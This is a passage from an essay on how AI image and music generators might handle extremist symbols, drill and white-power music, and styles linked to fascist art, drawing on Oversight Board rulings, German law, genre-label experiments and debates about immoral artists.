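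Meta's default for unclear intent would work badly for generative models. A prompt usually just describes what the user wants to see, whereas someone posting a picture to an audience has some reason to explain it. If a model refused whenever the purpose was unclear, it would refuse most plain requests for a rune, including those from novelists and students of Old Norse. Requiring users to state a purpose would not solve the problem, because they can easily make one up, such as "for a museum". On Instagram, a false explanation at least appears in public, where other users can challenge it.

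The German exception is also hard to apply to a prompt because it depends on why the symbol is used. A history teacher and a neo-Nazi could ask for the same flag in the same words. Section 86a mainly covers spreading symbols and using them in public, though it also covers producing material for those purposes. When a model generates a picture, it is seldom clear whether the picture will be hung in a classroom, displayed in the street or never shared.

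Models have options that moderators lack. The Board invited all three users to explain their posts and none replied, but a chatbot can ask a question while the user is still there. It can also build the context into the picture, for example by drawing an anti-Nazi sticker as a swastika falling into a bin, so that the meaning stays clear when other people share the image without the prompt. The German requirement that opposition be obvious at once works quite well as a design instruction, even for companies that German law doesn't bind. A user can still crop the picture to leave only the swastika, but this gains them very little because a swastika is easy to draw by hand.

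Meta's distinction between symbols that are mostly hateful and symbols with common harmless uses is worth keeping, because it sets different defaults for different symbols. Meta's reliance on specialists for the Odal rune is harder to copy when a user expects a picture within seconds. A language model that reads the whole conversation could do some of the specialists' work, but it would need current information. The training data of a model trained before October 2023 would not include what the red triangle has come to mean since.

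### The neon landscape and the Diwali card

The "black sun" in the neon landscape may only be an eclipse, so the model can draw a dark disc over the glowing grid. That would satisfy a user who wants an eclipse without giving a far-right user a symbol to use as a badge. Refusing would disappoint the first user even though neither has clearly asked for the far-right symbol.

Suppose the user replies, "No, the wheel with twelve bent rays." Now the request is for the emblem. Its origins and current use make it more like the Kolovrat than the Odal rune, as Meta treats them, so a sensible default would be to leave it out unless something in the conversation supports a harmless reading, such as a request to illustrate an article about far-right imagery or to draw a game scene where the wheel hangs in the villain's headquarters. The neon style is weak evidence by itself, but with the emblem it matches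 the fashwave artwork that GNET described, and nothing in a decorative landscape suggests criticism or reporting. The model could offer the same landscape with an eclipse and say that it has left out the emblem. The company would also have to check the finished picture, because a generator might draw the wheel for a user who wanted an eclipse, and classifiers can miss symbols hidden in a scene.

To handle the Diwali card correctly, a company's list of notorious emblems should name the Nazi swastika rather than just "the swastika", and its rule should say how to recognise it. The Nazi flag has a black swastika tilted onto one corner in a white disc on red, while Hindu swastikas usually stand upright and often have a dot in each quarter. But shape alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because Hitler's personal standard used an upright swastika and the arms of the Hindu and Nazi versions usually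 point the same way. Oil lamps, flower patterns and a festival greeting are better evidence than the angle of the mark.

The answer should be the same under German law. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the Federal Court of Justice held in 2007 that an act is not "use" of a forbidden symbol if it plainly doesn't conflict with the purpose of section 86a. An obviously religious card does nothing to revive the Nazi Party or make its emblem seem normal.

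A dishonest user could put the word "Diwali" in front of a request for a Nazi banner. The model can take the stated purpose seriously and draw what a Diwali card would contain. If the user insists on a white disc, a red field and an eagle, these details are evidence that the image isn't for the festival, and the model should decline to add them. When a family sincerely asks for a Diwali card with a swastika, a card with only lamps is a poor response. It would look harmless to the company, but the family asked for a sign of good fortune, and leaving it out would treat their symbol as if it were the Nazi one.

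## Musical genres and the suspicion they attract

Genre shapes a whole song, so a model can't leave the drill out of a drill verse the way it can leave a black sun out of a landscape. A company that distrusts a genre must therefore have its model either refuse the request or produce something else. Whether the distrust is reasonable depends a good deal on where it comes from.

### How genres come under suspicion

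A few genres exist to spread an ideology. According to ArtsHub, the white-power concerts called Rock Against Communism were a direct reaction to anti-fascist movements such as Rock Against Racism. The name later came to mean white-power rock in general. Fashwave is a more recent example. The founders of both genres borrowed their music, Rock Against Communism from punk and fashwave from synthwave. Rock Against Communism is a white-power genre because of its lyrics, record sleeves, bands and audiences rather than its sound.

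Other genres existed before extremists adopted them. Imogen Richards, a criminologist whom ArtsHub interviewed, mentions the Ku Klux Klan's "hatenanny" records of the 1950s and 1960s, whose name was a play on "hootenanny", an informal concert in the progressive folk movement. Neo-Nazis later moved into punk and its rough offshoot Oi!, partly to pick fights with anti-racist punks and partly to attract young people. Others formed their own branch of black metal, an abrasive kind of heavy metal. The youth wing of the German party AfD has made a dance track in favour of deporting migrants, and people who make racist songs with AI generators also borrow popular styles. Most people who play or enjoy folk, techno or black metal have no part in extremism, so a request for one of these genres is very weak evidence of the user's politics.

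Gangsta rap and drill have a bad reputation because of violent lyrics rather than any political movement. According to the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022), a group of drill performers may come from a single housing estate, and their lyrics often detail ongoing street conflicts. People fear that the performers mean what they say, or that their rivals will respond to a song with violence.

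A moderator reviewing a white-power song needs to know whether it promotes the cause, and one reviewing a drill verse needs to know whether it threatens anybody. For a folk song or a black metal track, the moderator needs to ask these questions only if something other than the genre gives a reason to.

### What a violent line asserts

Unlike someone in conversation, a singer who says "I shot a man" may only be playing a part. Johnny Cash sang about shooting a man in Reno just to watch him die. In *Rap on Trial*, a guide for defence lawyers, Lerner and Kubrin (2021) consider it almost unthinkable that a prosecutor would use that line in court. Yet American prosecutors have used rap lyrics as evidence in hundreds of cases since the late 1980s.

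Dunbar and Kubrin (2018), in *Imagining violent criminals*, describe the prosecution of McKinley "Mac" Phipps, a rising star of New Orleans rap. In 2000 someone shot a young man dead at a club where Phipps had come to meet fans. Witnesses said they had seen Phipps with a gun, but their accounts were inconsistent and no physical evidence tied him to the killing. The prosecutor cited his stage name, "Mac the Camouflage Assassin", and violent lines from his album. Phipps said the songs were about his father's time in Vietnam. The jury convicted him of manslaughter, and he received a 30-year sentence.

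Two conventions make this kind of evidence unreliable. One is the persona, a character the artist performs as, so "I" in a song need not refer to the artist. The rapper Rick Ross performs as a cocaine trafficker, but he used to be a prison guard. The other is exaggeration. A rapper who promises to murder a rival in a rap battle is mostly claiming to be the better rapper. The rapper Killer Mike says his name means that he kills microphones. Lerner and Kubrin trace this habit to "signifying", a verbal contest in Black American tradition that rewards exaggeration and wordplay.

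But rap also has a norm of "keepin' it real", so artists gain credibility by insisting that the persona is true. Ross vehemently denied his prison job before he admitted it. A listener who takes such claims at face value is making a mistake the performer encouraged. Lerner and Kubrin conclude that the norm makes lyrics less reliable as evidence, because it gives artists a reason to lie about crimes. That seems right, though some violent lines may still be true.

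Some courts have tried to distinguish lyrics about real crimes from fiction. In *State v. Skinner* (2014), the Supreme Court of New Jersey required a "strong nexus" between the specific details of the lyrics and the crime. A verse would fail this test if it only described shooting an unnamed enemy, but might pass if it included details of the actual killing. In *People v. Coneal* (2019), a California appeal court held that lyrics have minimal value as evidence that the events they describe happened, unless there is some way to tell which events are real.

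The conventions matter in civil law too. The rapper Drake sued Universal Music Group over "Not Like Us", a 2024 song in which Kendrick Lamar accuses him of paedophilia. The judge dismissed the case because listeners could not reasonably expect factual reporting from a song full of trash talk, threats and hyperbole, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drake’s ‘Not Like Us’ Universal Music Defamation Suit Tossed* (2025). Drake had argued that the song reached many people who knew nothing of the feud. The judge replied that protection for a work can't depend on how popular it later becomes, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Vargas Kendricks Not Like Us Is Nonactionable Opinion*. The appeal court heard the case on 4 December 2026. ABC News' *Drake's lawyer argues Kendrick Lamar's 'Not Like Us' crossed a line* (2026) reports that his lawyer accepts that nasty insults are part of rap battles but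 contends that this song went too far. Even if Drake loses, a company could decline to generate a similar accusation because its target is a real person.

### Experiments with genre labels

Listeners who knew these conventions would have no reason to take a violent lyric more literally because someone called it rap. To test whether the label has this effect, psychologists and criminologists have shown people the same words and changed only the name of the genre.

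Carrie Fried, an American psychologist, began this line of research in the 1990s. She used a passage from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio in which the narrator shoots a deputy. A preliminary test had found that readers could not easily tell the passage's genre. In her 1996 experiments, which Lerner and Kubrin summarise, people found the passage more offensive and dangerous when Fried called it rap than when she called it country. They also found it more offensive when she described the artist as Black rather than white. In 1999 she repeated the comparison of rap with country among people she approached in places such as shopping malls and coffee houses, and again found significantly more negative reactions to "rap". The bias varied with people's age, their taste in music and whether they had children.

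Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich (2016), in *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music*, tested whether the effect had persisted after the controversies of the 1990s. They ran three studies with Americans recruited online, excluding anyone who recognised the song. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate their agreement with 14 statements about how offensive the lyrics were, how far they needed regulation and how literally true they seemed. Study 1 reused Fried's passage. Study 2 used the brawl from Johnny Cash's "A Boy Named Sue", after a separate group of 35 people had failed to agree on its genre. Study 3 used Fried's passage again, described the songwriter as Black or white, and added a group that received no genre label.

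The table gives each effect size as Cohen's d, the difference between groups in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary.

| Study | People | Overall reaction | Need for regulation | Literalness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | not significant |
| 2 | 244 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | not significant |
| 3 | 325 | 0.31 | 0.30 | not significant | 0.36 |

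These effects are fairly small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means a random reader from the "rap" group would give a harsher rating than a random reader from the "country" group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Only the overall reaction and the wish for regulation differed significantly in all three studies. The result for literalness, which is the most relevant to persona, did not appear in the largest study, even though that study used the same lyrics as the first.

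The group without a label had an overall score of 4.06, almost the same as the 4.10 for "country" and lower than the 4.72 for "rap". So the difference arose because the word "rap" made people harsher, not because the word "country" made them lenient. The songwriter's race had no significant effect, contrary to Fried's 1996 result.

Dunbar and Kubrin then asked what people infer about the songwriter. They showed 548 people Fried's passage labeled as rap, country or heavy metal, with a photograph of a Black man, a photograph of a white man or no photograph. Heavy metal is a useful comparison because critics have also accused it of promoting violence. On a seven-point scale of bad character, participants rated the writer 4.79 when the label was rap, 4.49 when it was heavy metal and 4.34 when it was country, an effect of 0.33. The effect on the belief that he belonged to a gang was larger, at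 0.55. The label made no difference to participants aged 33 or under, and it mattered more to people who did not listen to rap.

The findings on race are harder to interpret. People judged the Black and white men in the photographs about equally, though they may have been guarding against appearing racist. When there was no photograph, 81 percent of those in the "rap" group imagined a Black songwriter, while nearly everyone in the other groups imagined a white one. People who imagined him as Black judged him more harshly, but most of them had also read the word "rap", so the study can't separate the effect of the imagined race from that of the label.

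These experiments are now part of the legal argument about rap. *Amicus Brief* (2026), which an outside party filed in Drake's appeal, cites several of them.

### When the label made no difference

*Character judgements of rap music fans* (Putter, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with different lyrics. The lyrics came from a defendant in a real murder trial and were crude, threatening and hostile to women. People in Australia and the United States judged the character of an 18-year-old African American athlete with good grades, who was described as a fan of the song rather than its author.

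In the first study, only some of the 300 participants saw the lyrics of the fan's favourite song. Participants rated how capable of murder the fan seemed on a six-point scale. A young man with no accusation against him scored 2.37 without the lyrics and 3.24 with them, while a young man on trial for murder scored 3.21 without the lyrics. The lyrics therefore raised a young man's score about as much as a murder charge did, although for a young woman the charge had a larger effect than the lyrics.

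In the second study, all 504 participants read the lyrics. Putter and colleagues labeled the song rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or gave no genre. The label did not significantly affect how capable of murder or how sexually aggressive the fan seemed. When asked to name the song's genre themselves, 81 percent of participants said rap or one of its subgenres, including 90 percent of those told it was pop.

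The two sets of results are compatible if a label matters mainly when the words leave the genre open. Fried's passage could have come from several kinds of song, so readers relied on the label. The lyrics in the 2026 study were so recognisably rap that readers identified the genre themselves and ignored the label. On this explanation, people in every group may have thought worse of the fan because of the genre. But they may equally have reacted to what the lyrics said about women. The second study can't separate the two explanations because it had no comparable lyrics from another genre.

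The second study could also have missed a modest effect. Fans of the "pop" song scored 0.19 points lower on capability for murder than fans of the "rap" song, with a margin of error of about 0.37 points either way. An effect as large as the one Dunbar and Kubrin found for bad character would be roughly 0.44 points on this scale, which is within that range. But the fan of the unlabeled song scored slightly higher than the fan of the "rap" song, the opposite of what a penalty for the word "rap" would produce.

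All the participants were human, and they read the lyrics without hearing any music. A language model trained on human writing and human ratings might have picked up the same bias, or its developer might have trained it away. Testing a particular model with matched pairs, requests that differ in only one feature, could show whether it has the bias. Unlike a reader, a generator also writes the lyrics, and the genre label affects what it writes. "A drill verse about a feud" will probably contain more guns than "a country ballad about a feud", so a filter that blocks more of the drill verses may be reacting to the words in them. To isolate the label's effect on a filter, a tester would have to keep the finished lyrics the same, as Fried did.

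### The drill clip on Instagram

The Oversight Board's drill case shows what can happen when moderators judge a genre they don't know well. In January 2022 an Instagram account that promotes British music posted 21 seconds of the video for "Secrets Not Safe", a new track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The Metropolitan Police emailed Meta asking it to review all posts with the track, because they feared it would provoke retaliation between gangs. Meta decided the clip contained a veiled threat and removed it.

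The account's owner appealed, which the system allowed only by mistake. An ordinary reviewer found nothing wrong and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta took it down again. The company also removed 52 other posts with the track, and its automatic matching system removed another 112. One of the posts was on Chinx (OS)'s own account. The penalty for it put him over the threshold for a permanent ban, and Meta later deleted the account.

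Meta's internal guidance requires two signals before moderators treat a post as a veiled threat. The primary signal can be a reference to past violence. The secondary signal is evidence from local experts or the target that the reference is threatening now. The Board agreed that the lyrics contained the primary signal, since they referred to a 2017 shooting between rival gangs. The police had supplied the secondary signal, but the Board found their evidence too weak. Nobody had shown that earlier lyrics had led to violence, and no target had reported feeling endangered. The Board held that Meta should therefore have given more weight to the artistic nature of the clip, particularly the "performative bravado" common in drill, and it overturned the removal in November 2022.

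Meta had also misunderstood the slang. It took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, while experts the Board consulted translated them as "gun" and "shot". The correct reading is more violent, but the Board used it and still found no credible threat, because knowledge of the genre's conventions made the lyrics look less dangerous.

Between June 2021 and May 2022, the police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies, all about drill, and the companies removed content in response to 879, according to corrected figures the police supplied after the ruling. Meta received 28 of these requests and removed content in response to 24. The number of removals doesn't prove that the requests were sound, since Meta also complied in this case. Meta had cited a report by the think tank Policy Exchange that linked drill to about a quarter of London's gang murders, but the 49 signatories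 of an open letter, including criminologists and social scientists, accused the report of confusing correlation with causation.

The Board treated genre as evidence of how seriously to take the words, but its ruling doesn't exempt drill from the rule on threats. The Board said art can contain veiled threats like any other medium, and a target's report of danger could have changed the outcome.

### A rule that varies with genre

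A moderation rule can also depend on genre. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where visitors type a request, hear the results from two music generators and vote for the one they prefer. A language model first checks each request and is instructed to reject references to copyrighted music, culturally insensitive themes and explicit themes, including profanity that would be atypical for the musical style. Swearing is acceptable in heavy metal, for example, but not in a nursery rhyme.

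This rule can permit a swear word in one song and forbid it in another. That is sensible for profanity, which people object to mainly because it may reach listeners who don't expect it. Parents who play a nursery rhyme to a toddler have good reason to object to swearing in it, while heavy metal fans have usually heard stronger language. The rule also makes an allowance for rap that participants in the label experiments tended not to make, provided the model treats swearing as typical of rap.

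Refusing crude lyrics in genres considered gentle has some awkward results. The model would refuse a comedian who wants a filthy nursery rhyme for adults, and might refuse a folk singer if it classifies folk as gentle. A user could also get swearing past the check by calling a song heavy metal, but this seems fair because the model would then presumably produce heavy metal.

The rule would be dangerous if a company extended it from profanity to hatred, because it would permit racist lyrics in Rock Against Communism, a genre that exists to spread them, on the grounds that they are typical there. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the rule only to profanity. A genre's norms can be evidence that listeners won't be shocked or that a threat is only a boast, but a call to expel a minority can still do harm when the audience expects it.

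### The drill verse and the wordless march

The user who asks for a drill verse about a feud has said that it is for a fictional character, so the model already knows what lawyers have to explain to juries, that the speaker is a persona. A model should write the verse if it would write a murder ballad about the same feud, and it should allow the slang, swearing and boasting that belong to drill. Softening the verse so that the rivals agree to talk would serve the user poorly.

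Specific details are the best guide to when this should change. The model should invent the names of people, gangs and streets, since real drill is so local that a convincing verse could otherwise mention a real dispute. If the user supplies the name of a living person, an actual estate and a recent shooting, the fictional character begins to look like a pretext. The model could then offer the verse with invented names, which would work nearly as well for a novelist but defeat the main purpose of someone who wanted to taunt a rival.

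This evidence gives much less support to the wordless march. Persona and exaggeration affect how we should understand a statement, but an instrumental march makes no statements. The label experiments all used written lyrics, so they don't show whether a genre's name would make people hear menace in a tune.

Asking for music in the style of a neo-Nazi band is better evidence of harmful intent than asking for black metal, because such a band exists to promote the cause and black metal does not. But a composer scoring a film about skinheads might name the same band. The model could translate the request into musical terms, such as distorted guitars, a stamping beat and a tempo, and tell the user that it has used these in place of the band's name. The composer would still get a usable march. If the user then asked for a title about racial war or a sleeve with a black sun, the model would have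 something more definite to refuse. A request for Oi! or black metal that names no such band needs no special treatment.

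## Visual styles with a political past and the imitation of extremist artists

A composer who names a neo-Nazi band in a prompt may only want its guitar sound, and illustrators use names in the same way. "Lit like a Riefenstahl film" is quicker to type than a list of camera angles. But the name also refers to a political career, and critics disagree about whether the politics is visible in the pictures.

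### Sontag on fascist art

The best-known argument that a visual style can carry political meaning is "Fascinating Fascism" (1975), in which Susan Sontag attacked the revival of Leni Riefenstahl's reputation. Riefenstahl had directed *Triumph of the Will*, about the Nazi Party's 1934 rally in Nuremberg, and *Olympia*, about the 1936 Berlin Olympics. In the 1970s she published *The Last of the Nuba*, a book of colour photographs of a people in southern Sudan. Her defenders took it as proof that she had always cared about beauty rather than politics. Sontag thought Riefenstahl was continuing her Nazi work in the book, because she admired the Nuba for their perfect bodies, their wrestling and their splendid funerals, and took little interest in their thinking.

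Sontag also described the features of fascist art in general: crowds gathered around an all-powerful leader or force, people turned into things and the things multiplied, constant motion alternating with stiff, "virile" posing, and surrender and death made glamorous. Much of this concerns what a work depicts. A soft crayon drawing of a crowd saluting its leader would still have many of these features.

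Sontag admitted that the same features also occur in plenty of works with no fascist purpose, such as Walt Disney's *Fantasia*, Busby Berkeley's musical *The Gang's All Here* and Stanley Kubrick's *2001*. She thought the muscular Atlas outside Rockefeller Center in New York came from the same taste as the bronze giants of Arno Breker, Hitler's favourite sculptor. In *Sontag, Star Wars, and Scott*, the blogger medievalkarl adds the medal ceremony from *Star Wars* and sets it beside a shot of the crowds in *Triumph of the Will*. The ceremony honours rebels against an empire, so the composition can serve either side.

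Sontag could reply that Berkeley's dancers offer a milder version of the same pleasure. That may be good criticism, but it's a poor basis for refusing requests, because a filter that blocked symmetrical masses of people would also block pictures of marching bands and Olympic opening ceremonies.

Sontag also relied on more than the look of the photographs. She conceded that without Riefenstahl's name on the Nuba book, readers might not have suspected who took them. She saw the connection when she read the photographs together with Riefenstahl's long text and compared them with the films. A model that receives only "wrestlers at sunset, low camera" has none of these contextual cues.

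Quillette's *The Feminist, the Filmmaker, and the Führer* (2025) calls Sontag's essay moralistic and complains that it reverses her earlier praise of Riefenstahl. Sontag's stated reason for changing her mind about such art was that a taste could be harmless in a small, educated minority and corrupting in mass culture: "Taste is context, and the context has changed." An image generator with millions of users is mass culture, so a company has some reason to worry about pictures that a gallery could safely hang. But Sontag supported her claim about how pictures affect people with observations about fashion rather than evidence that anyone's politics had changed.

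### Three political styles compared

The picnic poster would look very different if the user had named another political movement. The constructivists, who used their art to serve the Russian Revolution, built posters from diagonals, cut-up photographs, blocks of red and black, and heavy, plain lettering. The Italian futurists suggested speed by repeating and overlapping the outlines of a moving figure, and they scattered type across the page. A typical Third Reich poster shows a few solid, idealised people, often seen from below against a simple background.

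Sontag thought the official art of fascist and communist states had a lot in common, including monumental forms and crowds honouring a hero. In her view, communist art promoted an ideal morality, whereas fascist art promoted an ideal of physical perfection. Her comparison fits the heroic painting of Stalin's time better than constructivism, which the Soviet authorities had pushed aside by the mid-1930s.

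Many people would refuse the Third Reich picnic and allow a constructivist or futurist one. It is surprisingly hard to find a principle that gives this result:

- **The crimes of the regime.** The Soviet state killed millions of people, so this principle would also count against constructivism.
- **The beliefs of the artists.** Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded futurism, glorified war in his manifesto of 1909 and later supported Mussolini. By this principle futurism would be among the first styles to go.
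- **The origin of the style.** Ludwig Hohlwein designed posters for the Nazi regime, but he had developed his bold, flat manner before the First World War in advertisements for clothes and for the Munich zoo. This principle would let his style through.
- **Present use.** If neo-Nazis now recruit with imitations of Third Reich posters, and hardly anyone recruits with constructivist ones, a company has a practical reason to treat them differently.

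Only the last of these can justify the usual intuition, and it depends on facts that vary between countries and over time. A Lithuanian whose grandparents were deported to Siberia may find a cheerful Soviet poster as offensive as a Nazi one. Offence is different from recruitment, but a company that cites offence as a reason to refuse one of these styles should also consider it when deciding whether to allow the other.

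Sontag noticed a similar double standard among film lovers. They let themselves be moved by Dziga Vertov's Soviet propaganda films, partly because they saw him as an attractive man who served a noble ideal, but claimed to admire only the beauty of Riefenstahl's. Sontag thought the two filmmakers' work was exhilarating in similar ways, and that fascism too stood for ideals that still attract people, such as community and courage. So a company that allows only one of the two styles should check that it isn't just expressing sympathy for the artist.

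Evidence about current use doesn't clearly favour a rule against Third Reich posters. According to the University of Zurich's *False heroes*, the German party AfD uses AI-generated images of strapping young men, blond women with pigtails and idyllic rural families. These images resemble the poster picnic in their subject. A user could get them by asking for a nostalgic photograph of a family in the country, without mentioning the Third Reich or a poster style.

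### Extremist pictures without an extremist look

People who want to spread hatred often avoid a Nazi look because it puts off newcomers and attracts moderators. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) studied images from threads on the message board 4chan where users discuss how to make propaganda, and from a Twitter account that shared similar material. They collected about 900 images from April to July 2024, used a detector to find the AI-generated ones, and sorted 66 of those by hand. They classed 28.8 percent of the 66 as antisemitic and 9.1 percent as containing Nazi imagery.

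These percentages correspond to 19 antisemitic images and 6 with Nazi imagery, so at least 13 of the antisemitic images had no Nazi imagery. One of the antisemitic images imitated the poster for a Disney-Pixar film and used a stereotype to mock Jewish families. The sample is small and comes from people who had gathered to make such images, so we can infer little from it about ordinary users. But if Nazi imagery was this uncommon even there, a filter for it would miss much of what committed antisemites produce.

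Avoidance is more deliberate in videos of Hitler's speeches. A more recent article from GNET describes how neo-Nazis upload short archive recordings to a commercial voice-cloning service and get back English speech with Hitler's tone and rhythm. They add popular music and keep most clips under 30 seconds. The videos show no swastikas or SS runes, and often just a dim silhouette of Hitler against a soft background. One, captioned "Growing up is realising who the villain really was", received 548,000 views on TikTok before the platform removed it. By September 2024, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, had counted more than fifty million views of AI-generated videos of this kind.

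A filter for Nazi visual style would find almost nothing in these videos, because a silhouette with soft music could just as easily appear in a perfume advertisement. The videos' meaning comes from the caption, the voice and the words of the speech. GNET reports that most moderation systems focus on images and symbols and largely miss synthetic speech. Checking the audio would therefore help a company that makes video or voice generators more than stricter rules on posters would.

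Gentle styles can also make harsh content easier to enjoy. On 27 March 2025 the White House posted a photograph of a crying woman whom immigration officers had arrested, and then a cartoon of the arrest in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese maker of animated films such as *My Neighbour Totoro*. OpenAI had released a new image generator two days earlier, and users were turning family photographs into Ghibli scenes. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) describes the cartoon as one of a series of jokes about deportation, including a Valentine's Day card.

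Critics disagreed about how the style affected the picture. Design Observer (2025) argued that the soft pastels and nostalgia helped obscure state violence. Robertson, in *ChatGPT’s Ghibli filter is political now, but it always was*, thought the wholesome style undercut the White House's message, because viewers sympathise with a sobbing cartoon woman rather than with the stern officer. She added that the same picture could pass for a protest against the arrests if somebody else had posted it.

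If Robertson is right, a company could not decide whether to allow the picture by inspecting it. She was unsure whether OpenAI should or could block such an image. A better reason to object is that the cartoon mocked a real, identifiable woman in distress. A rule against humiliating private individuals could apply to it in any style, although a model would need the original photograph or her name to detect that she was real.

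Other political groups have used charming styles in the same way. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026) reports on anti-migrant AI videos starring Amelia, a purple-haired cartoon schoolgirl from a British government-funded game meant to warn pupils about extremism. During the war with Iran in 2026, supporters of the Iranian government circulated Lego-style videos. New Lines Magazine's *Slopaganda comes of age* describes one in which a panicky toy Donald Trump sinks into a pile of files. In Taiwan, protesters used AI-generated birds and whales to rally support, and some people drew toad goblins as an attack, which *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) describes as hiding toxic content behind cute images. Nobody would respond to these cases by banning images of cartoon birds or toy bricks.

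### Four things a user may want from an imitation

A user may have several aims in asking a model to imitate an extremist artist. They may want a **technique**, such as a kind of brushwork or a guitar tone. They may want a recognisable **voice or likeness**, so that an audience would mistake the result for the artist's own work or presence. They may want the artist's **message**, or they may intend a **homage** to the person. The same categories apply to the request for a picnic in the style of a regime's posters, although it names a regime rather than an artist.

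| What the user wants | Wordless march | Poster picnic | Alpine watercolour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Distorted guitars over a stamping beat | Bold figures, a low viewpoint and period lettering | Pale washes and careful outlines |
| Voice or likeness | A track that fans would take for an unreleased recording | A fake original with a party imprint | A fake original with Hitler's signature |
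| Message | Racist ideas, which need a title, a sleeve or words | The family as a racial ideal | No political message in the landscape |
| Homage | A tribute for the band's followers | A celebration of the regime's family policy | A birthday tribute or an admiring caption |

Technique is harmless in all three requests, and a company can roughly separate it from likeness. During the Ghibli craze, ChatGPT would draw almost anything in the studio's style but would not draw the forest creature Totoro without some workaround, according to the Deccan Herald's *Studio Ghibli AI trend sends us back to simpler times*. Copyright was probably the reason for that limit, but a company could use a similar limit to allow imitation of a band's guitar sound but not its singer's voice.

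Likeness deserves more caution than style because it can deceive people and make a dead man seem present, as the cloned speeches do. A museum might have a good use for Hitler's voice in English, so a request for it isn't proof of bad intent, but a voice can do more damage than brushwork. The signature is the closest thing to a likeness in the watercolour. Konrad Kujau, who forged the Hitler diaries in the 1980s, also sold fake Hitler paintings. His buyers were paying for the name, so a model that leaves off the signature removes most of what would make a fake valuable.

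An artist's message often has little to do with technique. ArtsHub describes an Austrian neo-Nazi rapper known for racist parodies of hit songs, whose music accompanied the livestream of an attack on a German synagogue in 2019. Much of his sound therefore comes from the mainstream pop he parodies, and an instrumental in his style could resemble an ordinary hit without the vocals. Message and technique are more closely linked in the poster picnic, because the idealised bodies are part of both. The model could keep the viewpoint, colours and composition but give the family ordinary faces and figures. It could also keep the period lettering, since old German type was only one of several cues in the Instagram case.

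The style of Hitler's watercolours has nothing to do with his ideology. He painted most of them before the First World War, when he was selling views of buildings in Vienna and Munich, and they are conventional pictures of the kind that tourists bought. Because he mainly painted buildings, a mountain scene would not be typical of his work.

In the 1920s, Riefenstahl starred in Arnold Fanck's German mountain films, in which climbers strain towards beautiful and dangerous peaks. Sontag thought that audiences at the time had probably found these films apolitical. But she agreed with the critic Siegfried Kracauer that they were full of proto-Nazi feeling, because the longing for the summit resembled the later worship of Hitler. If she was right, an image of a heroic peak in Fanck's style would have more to do with Nazi ideas than an image of a valley in Hitler's style, yet a filter based on artists'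 names would probably block only the valley.

### Whether imitation honours the artist

Some people would still object to the watercolour because they think nobody should honour Hitler by imitating him. Philosophers have examined this kind of objection in a debate about immoral artists, which has mostly concerned film directors and musicians accused of sexual abuse.

One question in the debate is whether an artist's wrongdoing makes the work worse as art. The philosopher Berys Gaut defends a view called ethicism. On this view, as Matthes (2021) explains in *Immoral Artists*, a work prescribes certain responses to its audience, as a comedy prescribes amusement. If it would be wrong to respond that way, the work fails on its own terms and is to that extent flawed as art, though it may still be excellent overall. *Art, Emotion and Ethics*, a critical review of Gaut's 2007 book, calls this the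 merited response argument and lists two others. One is that moral qualities are literally a form of beauty or ugliness, and the other is that teaching us about morality is one of art's main merits.

Ethicism concerns the attitudes in a work, not the life of its maker. In *Ordinary Monsters*, Christopher Bartel extends it to the maker's life. A work alone doesn't fully determine its point of view, so critics look at when and where the artist made it, commonly using biography. Bartel sees no good reason to consider the rest of an artist's life but ignore their morals.

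Matthes accepts that this approach sometimes helps. A satire on violence may look different once we learn that its author was violent. But he thinks such cases are exceptional, and that the approach gives no clear reason to connect Hitler's crimes with his "unobtrusive cityscapes". According to Vidmar Jovanović's review of *Drawing the Line* (2022), Matthes's book on the subject, Matthes holds that an artist's wrongs damage a work only when they change its meaning, and that work made before the wrongs is unharmed. Hitler made most of his paintings before his political career.

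Generated pictures raise a further difficulty for Bartel's argument. If the maker's life helps determine a work's point of view, the life that matters for a generated watercolour is mainly the user's. The model has almost no information about that life, whereas Hitler's is well known. Ethicism is also a theory of artistic merit, and a model that refused every artistically flawed picture would refuse almost every request.

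The argument about honour bears more directly on refusal. Archer and Matheson (2019), in *When Artists Fall*, list imitation among the ways in which we sometimes honour people, alongside awards and statues. Their reasoning, applied to a request for an imitation, would go like this:

1. To honour someone is to identify them as a person others ought to admire.
2. Imitating an artist can be a way of honouring them.
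3. Admiration tends to spread from one quality of a person to others.
4. So imitating an immoral artist can suggest that their wrongs are tolerable, and may lead people to admire more than the art.

The imitator need not intend any of this. Archer and Matheson distinguish between what someone means to convey, the attitudes an act reveals, and the act's **public meaning**, which is what others can justifiably read into it in the circumstances. In their example, a comedian tells an ironic racist joke to ridicule racists. If the comedian expects neo-Nazis to adopt the joke as a slogan, that is a reason not to tell it.

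The second step is the weak one, because people also imitate artists to mock them, to learn from them or to illustrate a lecture. Archer and Matheson say only that imitation is *sometimes* an honour. Their main examples are awards such as the Oscars, in which an institution that claims to know good work praises the winner. A menu button labelled "Hitler watercolour" would be fairly close to that, since the company would be recommending the style to everyone, whereas it recommends nothing when its model answers one typed request.

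An image also has public meaning only if other people see it. Matthes concludes that individuals have a good deal of freedom in how they engage with immoral artists, at least when the engagement is relatively private. A watercolour in Hitler's style that stays on the user's computer does not publicly honour him. If the user posts it as "a landscape in the style of Adolf Hitler, a misunderstood painter", the honour comes from the caption, which would have the same effect beneath a genuine Hitler painting or a photograph of the Alps.

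Practical arguments for boycotting an artist don't help much either. Fans stop buying records partly to avoid giving the artist money or fame with which to do more harm. Hitler is dead, so a boycott can't stop him from doing more. A boycott could affect a neo-Nazi band that still performs, but the band earns nothing from a generated march in its style, which might even replace a purchase.

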